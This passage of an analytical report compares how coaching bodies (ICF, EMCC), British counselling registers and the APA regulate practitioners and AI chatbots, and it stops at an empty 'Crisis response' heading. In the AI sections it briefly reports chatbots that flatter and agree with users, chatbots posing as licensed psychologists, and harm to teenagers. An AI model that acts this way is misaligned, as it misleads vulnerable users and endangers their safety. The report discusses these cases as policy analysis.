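### How far does a disclaimer protect a company?

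In 2005, Recupero and Rainey found that some services sold as counselling were described in the small print as information only. With that wording, a site's owner can argue that no professional relationship exists, and therefore that nobody needs a licence or owes the client a therapist's duty of care.

As with therapy relabelled as coaching, this argument is weak when a therapist is actually treating someone. It is stronger for software that involves no practitioner, where the description may be accurate. But an accurate description of the product's status would not excuse a false claim about its safety or privacy.

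BetterHelp's disclaimer is more modest and denies only that the company itself provides the therapy clients receive. That could help the company if a client sues over a therapist's mistake. Its terms also release it from claims about the service and limit its liability to what the client paid in the previous 12 months, or roughly $3,100 to $4,700 at the weekly prices the FTC recorded. Most disputes must go to individual arbitration rather than court. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, and they raise the same doubts that Pergament had about earlier disclaimers, but they may still discourage a client from bringing a claim.

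They offer little protection against a government agency. BetterHelp's arbitration clause expressly leaves agencies free to investigate, and the FTC objected to the companies' use of small print in both of its settled cases. It accused Cerebral of burying disclaimers in dense privacy policies. It alleged that BetterHelp displayed its privacy promises in large, high-contrast text and put the link to its policy in barely visible writing at the bottom of the page.

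Disclaimers can also reflect real limits on what a practitioner may do. BetterHelp tells clients in Austria and Switzerland that their practitioners, who qualified in Germany, may not provide psychotherapy or treat medical conditions in those countries. It still calls their work "Therapy Services".

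## How do coaching and British counselling work without a licensing law?

No law licenses coaches or British counsellors, so their clients rely on voluntary organisations that set standards for their members and sometimes expel them. The main difference is that a public authority inspects British counselling registers that apply for its approval, whereas coaching bodies largely supervise themselves.

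### Codes and credentials for coaches

The International Coaching Federation (ICF), founded in 1995, accredits training courses, issues credentials and hears complaints under its own code of ethics. ICF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 59,063 members and 60,198 active credentials at the end of 2025. The three main credentials, from lowest to highest, are Associate, Professional and Master Certified Coach. ICF's *Professional Coaches Membership and Credentialing Fact Sheet* (2023) lists only 2,147 Master Certified Coaches among 50,424 credential holders.

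ICF's code is an enforceable standard, and the current version took effect in April 2025 after a 15-month review.

The European Mentoring and Coaching Council, now called EMCC Global, uses a different code. It wrote the first version with the Association for Coaching in 2016, according to *The Global Code of Ethics for coaches, mentors and supervisors*, and 12 organisations have now signed it. Under the December 2025 text, coaches must show clients the code before they start and tell them how to complain. They must also have a plan for their clients in case the coach falls ill or dies, which would have helped the clients of many early therapy websites.

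The code's website calls it a "guidance document", and the code itself states that it cannot be "a rule book exactly". But a member who breaks it may lose accreditation or membership if their own organisation chooses to enforce it. Each signatory runs its own complaints procedure and does not get involved in complaints about other signatories' members.

### How many coaches belong to a professional body?

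Nobody has a full list of coaches, so the share who belong to a professional body is uncertain. ICF's *Global Coaching Study* (2025) estimates that there are 122,974 coaches worldwide. By that estimate, just under half are ICF members.

The estimate is probably too low. To count coaches who belonged to no association, ICF's previous global study (ICF, 2023) started with the combined membership of ten other international coaching associations, which it put at about 31,000 after removing overlaps. Its survey had 1,935 respondents from those associations and 2,346 who belonged to none, or about 1.2 unaffiliated coaches for every member. Scaling up from such ratios, ICF estimated that some 31,000 practising coaches, or 28 per cent of the total, belonged to no association.

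This works only if the survey was as likely to reach an unaffiliated coach as a member of another association. ICF sent invitations to its own contact lists and asked members to pass the link to other coaches they knew, so 77 per cent of respondents were ICF members. A coach who took a weekend course, set up a website and never dealt with a professional body would have been among the least likely to receive the link. ICF acknowledged that it could not strictly validate its assumption that the other respondents were representative.

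Other counts are much higher, though they use looser definitions. ResearchAndMarkets' *United States Professional Coaching Industry Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at 232,000 in the United States alone, almost seven times ICF's 2022 estimate for all of North America. That figure comes from a press release for a market-research report, so it deserves some caution. Newcomb (2026), in *Leadership Rising*, cites a Forbes figure of about 4.7 million LinkedIn users with "coach" in their job title or headline, which presumably includes many football and swimming coaches. Even if only one in ten of these users offered the kind of coaching ICF certifies, ICF's members would be about an eighth of the field.

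### The Professional Charter

In 2011 ICF and EMCC filed a common code of conduct with the European Union. Coaching at Work's *Professional bodies in landmark self-regulation* described them as Europe's two largest coaching bodies and reported that buyers of coaching welcomed the step. Britain's Association for Coaching endorsed the code within weeks, according to HRZone's *UK Association of Coaching gets a code of conduct*.

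The code became known as the Professional Charter. Eight organisations signed a revised version, *The Professional Charter for Coaching, Mentoring, and Supervision* (2021), which entered the EU's database in 2022. EMCC Global's *Regulation Centre for Excellence* reports that EMCC has since begun another review.

The Charter mostly sets out how professional bodies should govern their members. Each body must hold its members to a code of ethics, publish a complaints procedure, and keep the people who oversee that procedure independent of its board. Complaints committees must include people from outside the organisation, unless the signatories set up a single independent board for the whole profession. The Charter recommends sanctions ranging from a warning to loss of membership.

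The text states that it "does not have the force of law" unless a regulatory authority adopts it. The database, which the European Commission runs jointly with an advisory committee, lists self-regulation initiatives across Europe but does not take complaints from clients.

The coaching bodies wrote the Charter themselves and submitted it to a public list, but ICF has credited the EU with a larger role. In 2021, ICF told Oregon's legislature that the EU had "established" the Charter. ICF's *The Professional Charter for Coaching, Mentoring and Supervision* (2023) suggests that coaches tell clients the EU "approved" coaching as a self-regulating profession. A client who read that wording could easily conclude that a European authority supervises coaches, but none does.

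ICF's complaints board also seems to fall short of the Charter, which requires outsiders. According to ICF's *Independent Review Board*, people who serve on the board must have been ICF members for at least three years and must remain members. The chair of ICF's global board makes the final appointments. ICF says the review board decides cases without oversight from the global board, which may well be true, but this doesn't meet the Charter's requirement.

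### Coaching by phone and video

Coaching moved to remote sessions earlier than therapy did, and with less argument. By 2012 the telephone was the most popular way to coach in North America, although only about 9 per cent of coaching in Western Europe took place by phone. The share of coaches who often used audio-video platforms doubled from 24 per cent in 2015 to 48 per cent in 2019. During the pandemic, 83 per cent of coaches increased their use of such platforms and 82 per cent held fewer sessions in person, according to ICF's *Key Takeaways on the Coaching Industry's Recovery From the Pandemic*.

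Neither ICF nor EMCC appears to have written a separate code for online coaching, as the National Board for Certified Counselors did for online counselling in 1997. Three practitioners, Nagel, Ritter and Anthony, wrote their own framework in 2011. In the updated version, *Ethical Framework for the Use of Technology in Coaching* (2019), they noted that coaching organisations still had not included the use of technology in their codes. They offered the framework to those organisations as a point of reference, but they had no members of their own, so no coach was bound by it.

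The large bodies then added technology to their general codes. The ICF code (2020) has a standard on technology-assisted coaching. The 2025 code also has one, which ICF wrote mainly with artificial intelligence in mind. It requires coaches to meet their ethical and legal obligations whatever technology they use. The *Global Code of Ethics* applies its rule on client boundaries to "physical and virtual interactions" and requires coaches to protect records in line with the law of the client's country.

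None of this is as specific as the counselling rules of the 1990s. The *Global Code of Ethics* does not require coaches to find out where a client is or whom to call in an emergency. One likely reason is that a coach in Ohio with a client in California needs no licence in either state. Coaches therefore rarely had to settle where a session takes place, a question that troubled online therapists for two decades.

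Another is that coaching bodies define their work as something other than treatment. *The Professional Charter for Coaching, Mentoring, and Supervision* places coaching outside mental health services and requires coaches to send people who need those services elsewhere. The rule is sensible for a planned referral, but it doesn't help much when a client who came to discuss a promotion says on a video call that they want to die, and the coach doesn't know what city they are in.

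ICF's *Ethical Insights and Considerations* (2025) requires coaches who work through a third party, such as a platform, to uphold the code "to the best of their ability", even if the third party holds the main contract with the client. The qualification is realistic, since a coach may not control how a platform stores messages. ICF (2026) sets separate standards for the platforms themselves, including those that employ or contract coaches and those that coaches pay to use.

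### What happens to a complaint

A client who wants to complain about an ICF coach must first answer a screening questionnaire. In the March 2026 version (ICF, 2026), the coach has to be a member or credential holder, and the complaint can't be about a business matter. ICF will not accept a complaint until any related lawsuit or prosecution is over. It also advises people without evidence not to file, because it cannot decide such a case if the coach denies the allegation.

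The client then fills in a form identifying the standards the coach has allegedly broken. The form from ICF (2024), last updated in May 2025, is only in English, but clients may answer in another language. ICF does not take anonymous complaints, and it shows the coach everything the client submits. It also refuses complaints about AI coaching that involves no human coach.

ICF sets a one-year time limit, but its documents differ on when the year starts. On the form, it starts on the date of the conduct. *Elements of ICF's Ethical Conduct Review Process* (ICF, 2024) also allows a year from the date the client discovered the conduct. A client who learned two years later that a coach had passed their notes to their employer would be in time only under the second rule.

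Once ICF accepts a complaint, at least two members of the review board investigate, and at least three others decide by a two-thirds majority whether the coach broke the code. A coach in breach normally agrees a "learning plan", such as further training, and completes it by a deadline. ICF may impose harsher sanctions if the breach warrants them, but the client cannot receive damages. A coach who rejects both the finding and the plan automatically loses their membership or credential, unless they win a reconsideration.

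### ICF's complaint figures

ICF publishes an annual report with a short, anonymised account of every case it accepts. The table combines the *2023 Ethical Conduct and Compliance Report*, the *2024 Ethical Conduct and Compliance Report* and the *Ethical Conduct and Compliance Report 2025* (2026). It lists each case under the year the complaint arrived, even if ICF decided the case later.

| Year filed | Complaints filed | Accepted for investigation | Breach found | What happened to coaches in breach | Other accepted cases |
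|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 6 | 3 | Three learning plans | Two cleared, one complaint withdrawn |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 5 | Two lost membership and credential, two learning plans, one let membership expire | None |
| 2025 | 39 | 8 | 2 | Two learning plans | Four cleared, two passed to ICF's education arm |

Over three years, 72 complaints led to ten findings of breach and two expulsions. Both expelled coaches had refused to accept the findings. One had allegedly spoken unprofessionally to a colleague in public, and the other had allegedly been dishonest and not kept to an agreement.

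In an older case, a client complained in 2022 of an intimate relationship with a coach. ICF found that the coach had breached all five standards named in the complaint, and reports that the outcome was a learning plan. As far as the published accounts show, coaches lost their credentials for rejecting ICF's judgment, while a coach who accepted it could keep theirs after a much more serious allegation. The accounts leave out details that might explain the difference.

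The coach who let their membership expire can go on coaching, because a voluntary body cannot stop former members from practising. This person allegedly failed to provide an agreement or turn up for sessions, and did not respond when ICF found four breaches. ICF says the coach would have to complete a learning plan if they came back.

Complaints to ICF more than doubled in 2025, but almost all of the increase came from complaints that ICF turned away as ineligible, which rose from six to 26. The number that passed this first check rose only from 12 to 13, so the increase is weak evidence about conduct. In 2023 and 2024, the only reason ICF gave for turning complaints away at this stage was that the person had no affiliation with ICF. Its examples for 2025 also include business disputes, problems within local chapters and cases under outside legal review. More people may have heard of the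 process without knowing what it covers, or ICF may have changed what it counts.

ICF deals with far more disputes about its name and logo. In 2025 it handled 281 brand and database problems, such as people advertising expired credentials. Handling these cases protects clients from false claims, and the problems are easier to find than misconduct in a private session because anyone can look at a website.

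Complaints about training providers had even milder results. ICF received 52 of them over the three years, and no provider lost its accreditation.

### Why are there so few complaints?

The eight complaints accepted in 2025 amount to about one for every 7,400 members. Comparing complaints with the number of clients gives a better sense of scale. According to ICF, the average active coach had about 12 clients in 2022, so its members were probably coaching more than half a million people at any one time, and 15 people filed a complaint in 2023.

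Good conduct could explain part of this. ICF's members have chosen to train and sign a code, and most of their clients are managers or executives who want help at work. These clients are less likely to be in distress than people who seek therapy, and a disappointing conversation about leadership does limited damage. Coaching is therefore likely to produce fewer serious complaints than psychotherapy.

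The rules on who may complain also keep the figures down. In 2025, two-thirds of complaints failed the first check. Others were rejected at the next stage because the evidence was too weak or the person had no relationship with the coach. The figures can't include clients who read the screening questions and gave up. Most coaching takes place in private, and a client whose only evidence is their memory of a phone call has a weak case.

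It is harder to tell how many clients know they can complain. In ICF's 2022 survey, employers or other sponsors paid for 57 per cent of coaching clients. An unhappy manager whose employer pays would probably ask human resources for a different coach, and ICF would never hear about it. Clients who pay for themselves can stop booking sessions. Many may not think a complaint is worth the effort, since ICF can at most put the coach on a learning plan or expel them.

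These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the complaint figures which of them hold. A survey could help distinguish them by asking former clients whether they had ever had cause to complain, whether they knew where to go, and what they did, but ICF's global studies survey coaches rather than clients. Without such evidence, the low numbers are equally weak support for the claims that coaching is safe and that misconduct is common but hidden.

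### The argument over regulating coaches

ICF wants professional bodies, rather than governments, to regulate coaching, and sees the Charter as a way to argue for this with officials. It gave its reasons in Oregon, where a proposal had grouped coaches with alternative therapists. ICF argued that coaching isn't therapy and that no other American state regulates coaching or defines it as therapy. It pointed to large companies and government agencies that use coaches, and said that its code, credentials and review board already protect the public.

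Part of this argument is persuasive. A law written for therapists would be a poor fit for someone who helps managers run meetings, and legislators would struggle to define coaching without including mentors, consultants and many managers. Large employers can also protect themselves by asking for references, insisting on a credential and dropping coaches who perform badly.

Critics can reply that ICF's safeguards cover only coaches who volunteer for them. The coaches most likely to cause harm have the least reason to join, and a member who gets into trouble can leave. Not every buyer is a large employer, and 43 per cent of clients in the 2022 survey had no sponsor. These clients have to judge a coach for themselves, and the title does not guarantee training.

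The distinction between coaching and therapy is also less clear-cut than ICF suggests. It depends on what happens in the session, where the coach is usually the only person taught to recognise the difference. Licensing law still applies to therapy sold as coaching, but it can be enforced only if someone notices that therapy is taking place. ICF's guidance on when to refer clients to a therapist should help coaches who read it.

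On balance, ICF has a good case against licensing everyone who coaches. Its claim that its own procedures protect the public is weaker, because most of the risk probably comes from coaches it has no authority over.

### British registers and the authority that checks them

British law protects some psychologist titles, but not "counsellor" or "psychotherapist". Since 2009 a statutory regulator, now called the Health and Care Professions Council, has controlled who may use titles such as "clinical psychologist" and "counselling psychologist". Anyone may still use the title "psychologist" on its own.

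Britain has a system for counsellors that falls between private self-regulation and licensing. The Professional Standards Authority is a public body that oversees the statutory regulators of doctors, nurses and other health professions. In 2012 Parliament also gave it the power to accredit voluntary registers. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), the largest body in the field, won accreditation for its register in 2013, and several other bodies have since done the same.

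To accredit a register, the Authority assesses how the organisation running it governs itself, what training and conduct it requires of registrants, how it keeps the register accurate and how it handles complaints. Since 2021 the Authority has also assessed whether the benefits of registrants' work outweigh the risks, so a well-run register should fail if its registrants offer a harmful treatment. If a register falls short, the Authority can set conditions on its accreditation, suspend it or withdraw it.

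The Authority does not examine individual counsellors or decide complaints about them. It also has weaker powers over counselling than over the statutory professions. If a statutory regulator is too lenient with a dangerous doctor, the Authority can take the decision to court. It can't do this when an accredited register is too lenient with a counsellor, although it can raise the matter when it reviews the register.

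A counsellor who loses their place on a register can no longer advertise as a registrant or display the Authority's quality mark. They are likely to lose some work, because many employers ask for registration. Accredited registers also take account of each other's decisions, which makes it harder to join one after being expelled from another. But the counsellor may keep seeing private clients under the same title. The register has no power to restrict somebody dangerous, though criminal law and a separate barring scheme for work with children and vulnerable adults can do so.

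BACP approached online work much as the American bodies did. It published guidelines for online counselling in 2001 and revised them in 2005 and 2009. Kate Anthony, who wrote the independent framework for coaches with two others, helped write them. In 2021 BACP added a description of the skills therapists need to work online and by phone. These documents were advisory, and members' enforceable duties came from BACP's general ethical framework, which applies in any medium.

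### The British debate on statutory regulation

Before this system existed, Britain came close to regulating counselling by law. In 2007 the government proposed to put counsellors and psychotherapists under the statutory regulator that was about to take on psychologists. Officials then spent several years working out the details. Practitioners disagreed strongly on one of the hardest questions, which was whether counselling and psychotherapy were separate professions with different entry standards. Some also feared that a health regulator would impose a medical view of their work.

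A new government dropped the plan in 2011 and chose accredited voluntary registers instead, reserving statutory regulation for cases where voluntary registration was not enough. In 2025, ministers were still telling Parliament that they had no plans to regulate counsellors and psychotherapists by law, though they were keeping the question under review.

Supporters of regulation argue that a therapist expelled for abusing a client should not be able to open a new practice under the same title. Accreditation cannot prevent that, even when the registers work well. But it is hard to decide what a law should protect. Reserving only the titles would leave the same gap as in Alaska, since the expelled therapist could continue as a "wellbeing practitioner". Reserving the activity would require a legal definition of counselling that excluded priests, teachers and helpline volunteers.

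### How the two systems compare

| | Coaching under ICF | British accredited counselling registers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Members and credential holders | Practitioners who join a register |
| Who checks the organisation | No public authority | The Professional Standards Authority |
| Who decides complaints | ICF members whom the chair of its board appoints | The register, through a process that the Authority assesses |
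| Heaviest sanction | Loss of membership and credential | Removal from the register |
| Can the person still practise? | Yes, as a "coach" | Yes, as a "counsellor" |

The British counselling system is more independent than the coaching one. If an accredited register staffed its complaints process only with its own members, an outside body could object and threaten its accreditation. ICF's apparent departure from the Charter has no similar consequence, because the organisations that signed the Charter also review it.

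Both bodies are limited because practitioners don't have to join, though British employers have given counsellors a stronger reason to do so. Their heaviest sanctions are almost identical on paper, but future clients can find out more about BACP's. BACP publishes the names of members it expels and its reasons, while ICF keeps its cases confidential and removes names from its reports. A client can check whether a coach currently holds an ICF credential, but can't learn from those reports whether the coach has lost one.

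Neither system controls movement between the two fields, so a counsellor removed from a British register can start again as a coach without telling anyone. Accredited registers would take the removal into account if the counsellor applied to them, but ICF is not an accredited register, and nobody needs to join it to coach.

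## What have professional bodies said about AI?

Professional bodies have written far more about practitioners who use AI than about software that does a practitioner's job. A psychologist who lets a program draft session notes still has a licence and a code of ethics, so a professional body only has to explain how existing duties apply. A company that sells a chatbot as a coach or companion has neither. ICF responded by writing voluntary standards for such products, while APA has mostly asked the government to act.

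### Rules for practitioners who use AI

In June 2025 APA published *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology*, for psychologists who use AI in clinical decisions, documentation or contact with patients. *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice* (Talbot, 2025) lists its main points as transparency with clients, safeguards against bias, data privacy, checking that a tool works, and human oversight. Only about one practitioner in ten was using AI for administrative tasks that year, so APA responded much more quickly than it had to telepsychology.

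The American Psychological Association is taking longer to revise its enforceable code. According to *Ethics Committee Presents*, the task force revising the code was still working from a draft in August 2026, more than a year after public comment closed. The draft lists artificial intelligence and the development of digital therapeutics among the activities it covers. If adopted, this would make it clearer that psychologists who help build a chatbot are bound by the code in that work.

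Counsellors have received similar advice. The American Counseling Association's *Recommendations for Practicing Counselors and Their Use of AI* is fairly enthusiastic, suggesting that AI could "revolutionize the field" if counsellors keep to ethical standards. Its companion text for clients, *Recommendations for Client Use and Caution of Artificial Intelligence*, begins its advice on making an informed decision with what "your counselor should explain to you", which is of little use to someone who uses a chatbot without a counsellor.

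In Britain, BACP's ethical framework covers counsellors who use AI but not companies that offer AI in place of a counsellor. *The Global Code of Ethics* for coaches has the same limit, although its introduction mentions AI as one of the technologies that support coaching.

Other bodies give much the same advice. The Australian Psychological Society holds psychologists fully responsible for anything an AI tool produces in their practice. A particular worry is software that writes session notes and then suggests next steps, because a busy clinician may start to rely on the suggestions. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy offers six principles, which it states are neither APA policy nor a practice guideline. The first is that AI should augment people rather than replace them. *The Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (2026) is another introductory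 text for psychologists.

In September 2025, the International Coaching Federation (ICF) issued its *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Client Protection Guidelines* for coaches, but only members can read them. This is an odd choice for a document about protecting clients, who have to rely on their coach's account or someone else's summary to learn what the guidelines say.

One such summary, *ICF AI guidelines and the coaching platform*, comes from the developer of a product for coaches. It says coaches should never enter information that identifies a client into an AI system, and should prefer models that run within their own environment when they work with client data. They should also add a clause on AI to the coaching agreement and keep a written policy. They remain responsible for every decision. The summary lists undisclosed AI and AI that communicates with clients among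 the inappropriate uses. The second is surprising, because ten months earlier ICF had published standards for chatbots that communicate with clients. It may be meant only to stop coaches from letting software answer in their place.

The guidelines can, to some extent, be enforced indirectly. The ICF code already covers coaches' use of technology, so a coach who pastes a client's confidential information into a public chatbot could face a complaint.

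### ICF's standard for AI coaches

Terblanche (2020) found no peer-reviewed articles on AI coaching in organisations in the first ten pages of Google Scholar results. Terblanche argued that an AI coach should count as a new type of coach rather than another medium for a human coach. The older rules for online practice did not make this distinction.

In April 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared, the International Coaching Federation (ICF) set up a working group of seven people that included Terblanche. Several members came from AI coaching firms, such as Rocky.ai and TruMind.ai. The group produced the ICF's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards*, released in November 2024. It is the most detailed attempt by any of these bodies to set out how software should behave when no practitioner is present.

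The standard has 13 sets of requirements in six domains. Four domains adapt ICF's competencies for human coaches: foundation, which covers ethics and a coaching mindset; co-creating the relationship; communicating effectively; and cultivating learning and growth. ICF added one domain for assurance and testing and another for technical factors such as security and accessibility.

ICF also sorts products into four types. Scheduling and data-processing tools assist a human coach, for instance by sending reminders or analysing feedback. Interactive tools engage the client directly through means such as quizzes and e-mail prompts, and conversational tools include chatbots, voicebots and avatars. Most of the requirements apply to interactive and conversational products, because these handle more sensitive subjects and can reach far more people than a human coach.

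Many requirements have a basic level, which ICF considers the minimum for an effective system, and an advanced level that builds on it.

| Subject | Basic level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the client that the system is not human before coaching starts | Repeat this at least once in every session |
| Limits | State the system's relevant limits before coaching starts | State them again during use, when relevant |
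| Consent | Get the client's agreement to AI coaching, stating that no human will be involved | None |
| Mental health | Warn that the system is not meant for mental health and say how to get help | Look for signs of risk and, if there are any, explain the system's limits |
| Human coach | Give instructions for finding one | Let the client book or reach one through the system |
| Access to data | Document who in the company can see client data, and users' own access | Publish who else may see the data and where it is stored |

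Suppose a company wants its coaching chatbot to meet the basic level for disclosure, limits and consent. It gives the chatbot a name and icon that are obviously not human, as ICF suggests. On the sign-up screen, the company states that the user will be talking to software that cannot judge legal or medical questions, and that no human will take part. The user ticks a box to agree. The company has met all three requirements with one screen, which it never has to show that user again.

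That is reasonable for someone who wants help with a job interview. It is less adequate for someone who talks to the chatbot every night for six months, and the advanced level deals with this by requiring reminders. There is no advanced level for consent, but ICF separately requires a product to ask for agreement to most new uses, so a user who moves from interview practice to marital problems may get another chance to refuse.

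The mental health requirement is the weakest of those in the table. ICF introduces it by saying that a system should actively search for signs of risk, but leaves the search out of the basic level. A company can therefore meet that level with a warning and a helpline number at sign-up, even if the chatbot fails to notice when a user later writes that they want to die. Another basic requirement calls for regular assessment of the client's emotional state, but the response only has to be appropriate "most of the time", which is not good enough for a suicidal user. No requirement covers the user's age or location, which online therapists found hard to establish in the 1990s.

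At the basic level, the data requirement also leaves a gap that matters after the BetterHelp case, because a company must say which of its own people can see client data but does not have to name any outside firm that receives it.

Some requirements are stricter than earlier ones. Encryption is compulsory, which it was not in the 1997 counselling standards. A company must also run studies to support its claims about the product and have at least one coaching expert review the design. But the advanced requirement on bias calls for quality checks that "guarantee biases to be rare or non-existent", which no careful developer could promise.

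### Has anyone certified an AI coach?

No AI coach appears to be independently certified against the International Coaching Federation (ICF) standard. The ICF expects companies either to certify themselves or to pay a third party to do it. Companies can also choose which elements they claim to meet, so one could truthfully advertise that its chatbot meets the requirements on disclosure and encryption without mentioning that it fails the one on mental health.

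The International Coaching Federation (ICF) provides a self-assessment worksheet, the *AI Coaching Standards Self-Scoring Tool*. Its main AI page, *Coaching + AI*, offers this worksheet, examples and a list of questions for buyers, but no certification scheme or register of conforming products.

Companies have looked for other ways to show a connection with ICF:

- Coachvox, which sells AI versions of coaches, advertises that it has become an ICF business partner. It presents this as evidence that AI can meet professional standards "when built correctly", but a partnership is not a test of the product.
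- CoachHub, a coaching platform, has ICF's German chapter on the advisory group for its AI coach, according to Learning News' *CoachHub and ICF Germany Partner to Shape the Future of AI Coaching*. The chapter may well have improved the product, but having helped to shape it, the chapter would be a poor choice of independent assessor.
- Calibrate, which evaluates recordings of coaching sessions, classes itself in Calibrate's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* as a data-processing tool. That seems right, since it does not talk to the client. But companies choose their own category, and a data-processing tool escapes the requirements on disclosure, consent and mental health.

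*ICF AI guidelines and the coaching platform* is a developer's assessment of its own product against ICF's guidelines for coaches. It reports that the product met ten points, partly met six and failed none. One of the six was the rule against putting identifying information into open AI models. Coaches who choose the product's cloud option send out full transcripts, including names. The developer discloses this and suggests using a local model instead, but an outside assessor might have scored it as a failure.

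ICF has not published a revised edition. It was still offering the 2024 text in November 2026, although The Coaching Cafe Podcast has mentioned that an update is under way. The standard is dated because it treats the use of large language models to understand a client as an advanced feature, when most chatbots now run on these models.

### APA's demands on chatbot companies

The American Psychological Association's (APA) main text on software used without a practitioner is the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025). The APA has not written a technical standard for chatbots. The advisory covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and wellness apps with or without generative AI. It applies based on how people use a product, so a company cannot avoid the advice by saying that its chatbot is only for entertainment.

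In its advisory, APA tells the public not to use any of these products in place of a qualified professional. It accepts that some apps built for mental health may reduce stress, loneliness, depression or anxiety, but finds no comparable evidence for general chatbots. One of its main worries is that chatbots tend to agree with users, whereas a therapist would sometimes challenge them.

APA wants developers to make it clear throughout that the user is talking to AI, to detect and interrupt harmful conversations, and to give people in crisis a direct route to human help. It also wants an independent party to audit any model meant for wellness or mental health before release, and people to keep checking a representative sample of conversations afterwards. These checks are considerably stricter than ICF's self-certification.

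The two bodies also disagree about design. APA wants developers to limit a chatbot's memory, so that users do not feel they are in a continuous relationship, and to prompt users to take breaks. ICF requires a coaching system to adapt to what the client has said before and to remind clients regularly to keep practising. ICF's advanced level calls for praise that is "pleasantly surprising to the client", while APA lists hearty affirmation among the features that can encourage dependency. A coaching system that forgot a client's goals every week would be little use, so ICF has good reason to want memory. But many people use one chatbot for both coaching and emotional support, and its developer could not fully satisfy both bodies.

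### Asking for law instead of writing a code

APA began asking federal agencies to act before it published any of this guidance. In December 2024 it wrote to the FTC. It wanted the FTC to investigate whether Character.AI, an app on which users talk to AI characters, and other companies were deceiving people, according to Harrison Dupré, in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. Harris (2025) quotes APA's complaint that the chatbots were "not FDA-cleared digital health tools" and did not have to show that they were safe or effective. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices.

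APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, took the case to an FTC panel in February 2025. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports that Evans described lawsuits over two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. An FTC inquiry could force companies to hand over internal data, which no professional body can do. The FTC's spokesperson told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that she could not comment.

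Consumer groups also tried licensing law. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) is a complaint to the FTC and every state's attorney general and mental health licensing boards. In effect, the groups asked the boards to treat a chatbot that claims to be a therapist like a person who practises without a licence. They sent copies to APA and the American Counseling Association.

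On 6 November 2025 the American Psychological Association (2025) also presented to an FDA committee on AI devices for mental health. The FDA's role depends heavily on what a company claims, so a wellness app that makes no medical claims escapes regulation as a medical device, even if thousands of people use it for depression. The association wants the government to close this gap, restrict the commercial use of what people tell chatbots, and require independent testing of systems that children can use.

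APA also wants a law against chatbots posing as licensed professionals. This would stop a chatbot from inventing a psychologist's licence number, but it would have the usual weakness of title protection, which is that a company can switch to an unregulated title. APA notes that most states do not regulate the word "therapist".

The American Medical Association has made a similar request, writing to the leaders of three congressional groups to ask for safeguards on mental health chatbots, as Open Minds' *The AMA Urges Congress To Establish Safeguards For AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports. ICF, which argues against government regulation of human coaches, has relied on its voluntary standard.

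### Were they quicker than in 1997?

| Text | Timing | Who it is for | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling standards, 1997 | Two years after the certifier set up its task force | Online counsellors | Possibly loss of the certificate |
| ICF's AI standard, November 2024 | Two years after ChatGPT's release | Developers, buyers, coaches and clients | None |
| APA's practice guidance, June 2025 | About two and a half years after | Psychologists | None of its own, but the ethics code still applies |
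| ICF's guidelines for coaches, September 2025 | Nearly three years after | ICF's coaches | None of their own, but the ICF code still applies |
| APA's health advisory, November 2025 | Three years after | The public, clinicians, developers and policymakers | None |

The bodies took about as many years to respond to AI as they had to online practice, but many more people were already using the technology by the time they did. When NBCC began work in 1995, only a dozen or so therapists were practising on the web. By the time APA issued its advisory, emotional support was one of the most common uses of chatbots.

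The audience has also changed. The 1997 standards were for people who could lose a certificate, but the strongest demands in ICF's AI standard and APA's advisory are aimed at companies that neither body can penalise for ignoring them.

### Are they protecting their members' trade?

APA's members earn their living from work that chatbots now offer cheaply or free, so some suspicion of the advisory is reasonable. Parts of it would clearly benefit them. APA wants psychologists involved throughout the development of safety features, public money for AI tools that support the existing health system, and continued funding to train and keep mental health professionals.

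APA's advice to use chatbots only alongside a qualified professional is of little help to people who do not have one. APA recognises that many people turn to chatbots because they have no insurance or cannot find a provider. Without a chatbot, even a mediocre one, these people may get no help at all.

But most of APA's other demands would bring psychologists little business. Psychologists gain almost nothing when a chatbot gives a suicidal user a crisis number, or when a company stops selling records of private conversations. A ban on fake licences does protect the value of real ones, but it also protects clients.

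Psychologists also seem less hostile to chatbots than the objection implies. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an American Psychological Association (APA) survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026. Although 93 per cent had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, 54 per cent were comfortable with some patients doing so, and 40 per cent were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional was available. Only 24 per cent thought patients would one day prefer a therapy chatbot to a human, so respondents as a group do not seem to expect to lose their clients. However, the APA had invited more than 22,000 people, and the few who replied may not be typical.

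ICF may have the opposite interest. In the International Coaching Federation's press release *ICF Defines Coaching Best Practices for AI Applications* (2024), its chief executive was "optimistic" that AI would make coaching more accessible. The standard's foreword predicts that cheap AI coaching could greatly enlarge the market. AI coaching firms were also represented in the working group, so it is natural to suspect that ICF made its requirements too easy to meet. The basic rule on mental health partly supports that suspicion.

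Better evidence would help to separate self-interest from sound advice, though for coaching it will be hard to get. Two coaching scholars, Bachkirova and Kemp (2024), point out in *'AI coaching'* that people do not agree on what coaching is, which complicates any comparison between a human coach and an AI one. Therapy has better-established measures, and the American Psychological Association (APA) wants researchers to test chatbots against proven treatments once there is evidence that they work and do no harm. Those tests would show whether a chatbot is as good as a therapist, but people who cannot get a therapist need to know whether a chatbot is safe and better than waiting. The APA lists this question among those for researchers, but it has already advised the public without an answer.

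## What rules have AI companion companies set themselves, and do their products follow them?

Character.AI and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have tightened their rules on emotional conversations since the summer of 2025. Both were facing lawsuits over harm to young users, and California was preparing a law.

Many of these rules, like the counselling standards of 1997, are promises that a provider makes about itself, but they are much easier to check. Researchers who audited therapists' websites could only read what practitioners promised. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot the words of a suicidal teenager, read the reply, and send the same words again after the next update. To test a therapist this way, a researcher would have to pose as a client for weeks, taking appointments that somebody else needed, and would learn about only one therapist.

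### Crisis response

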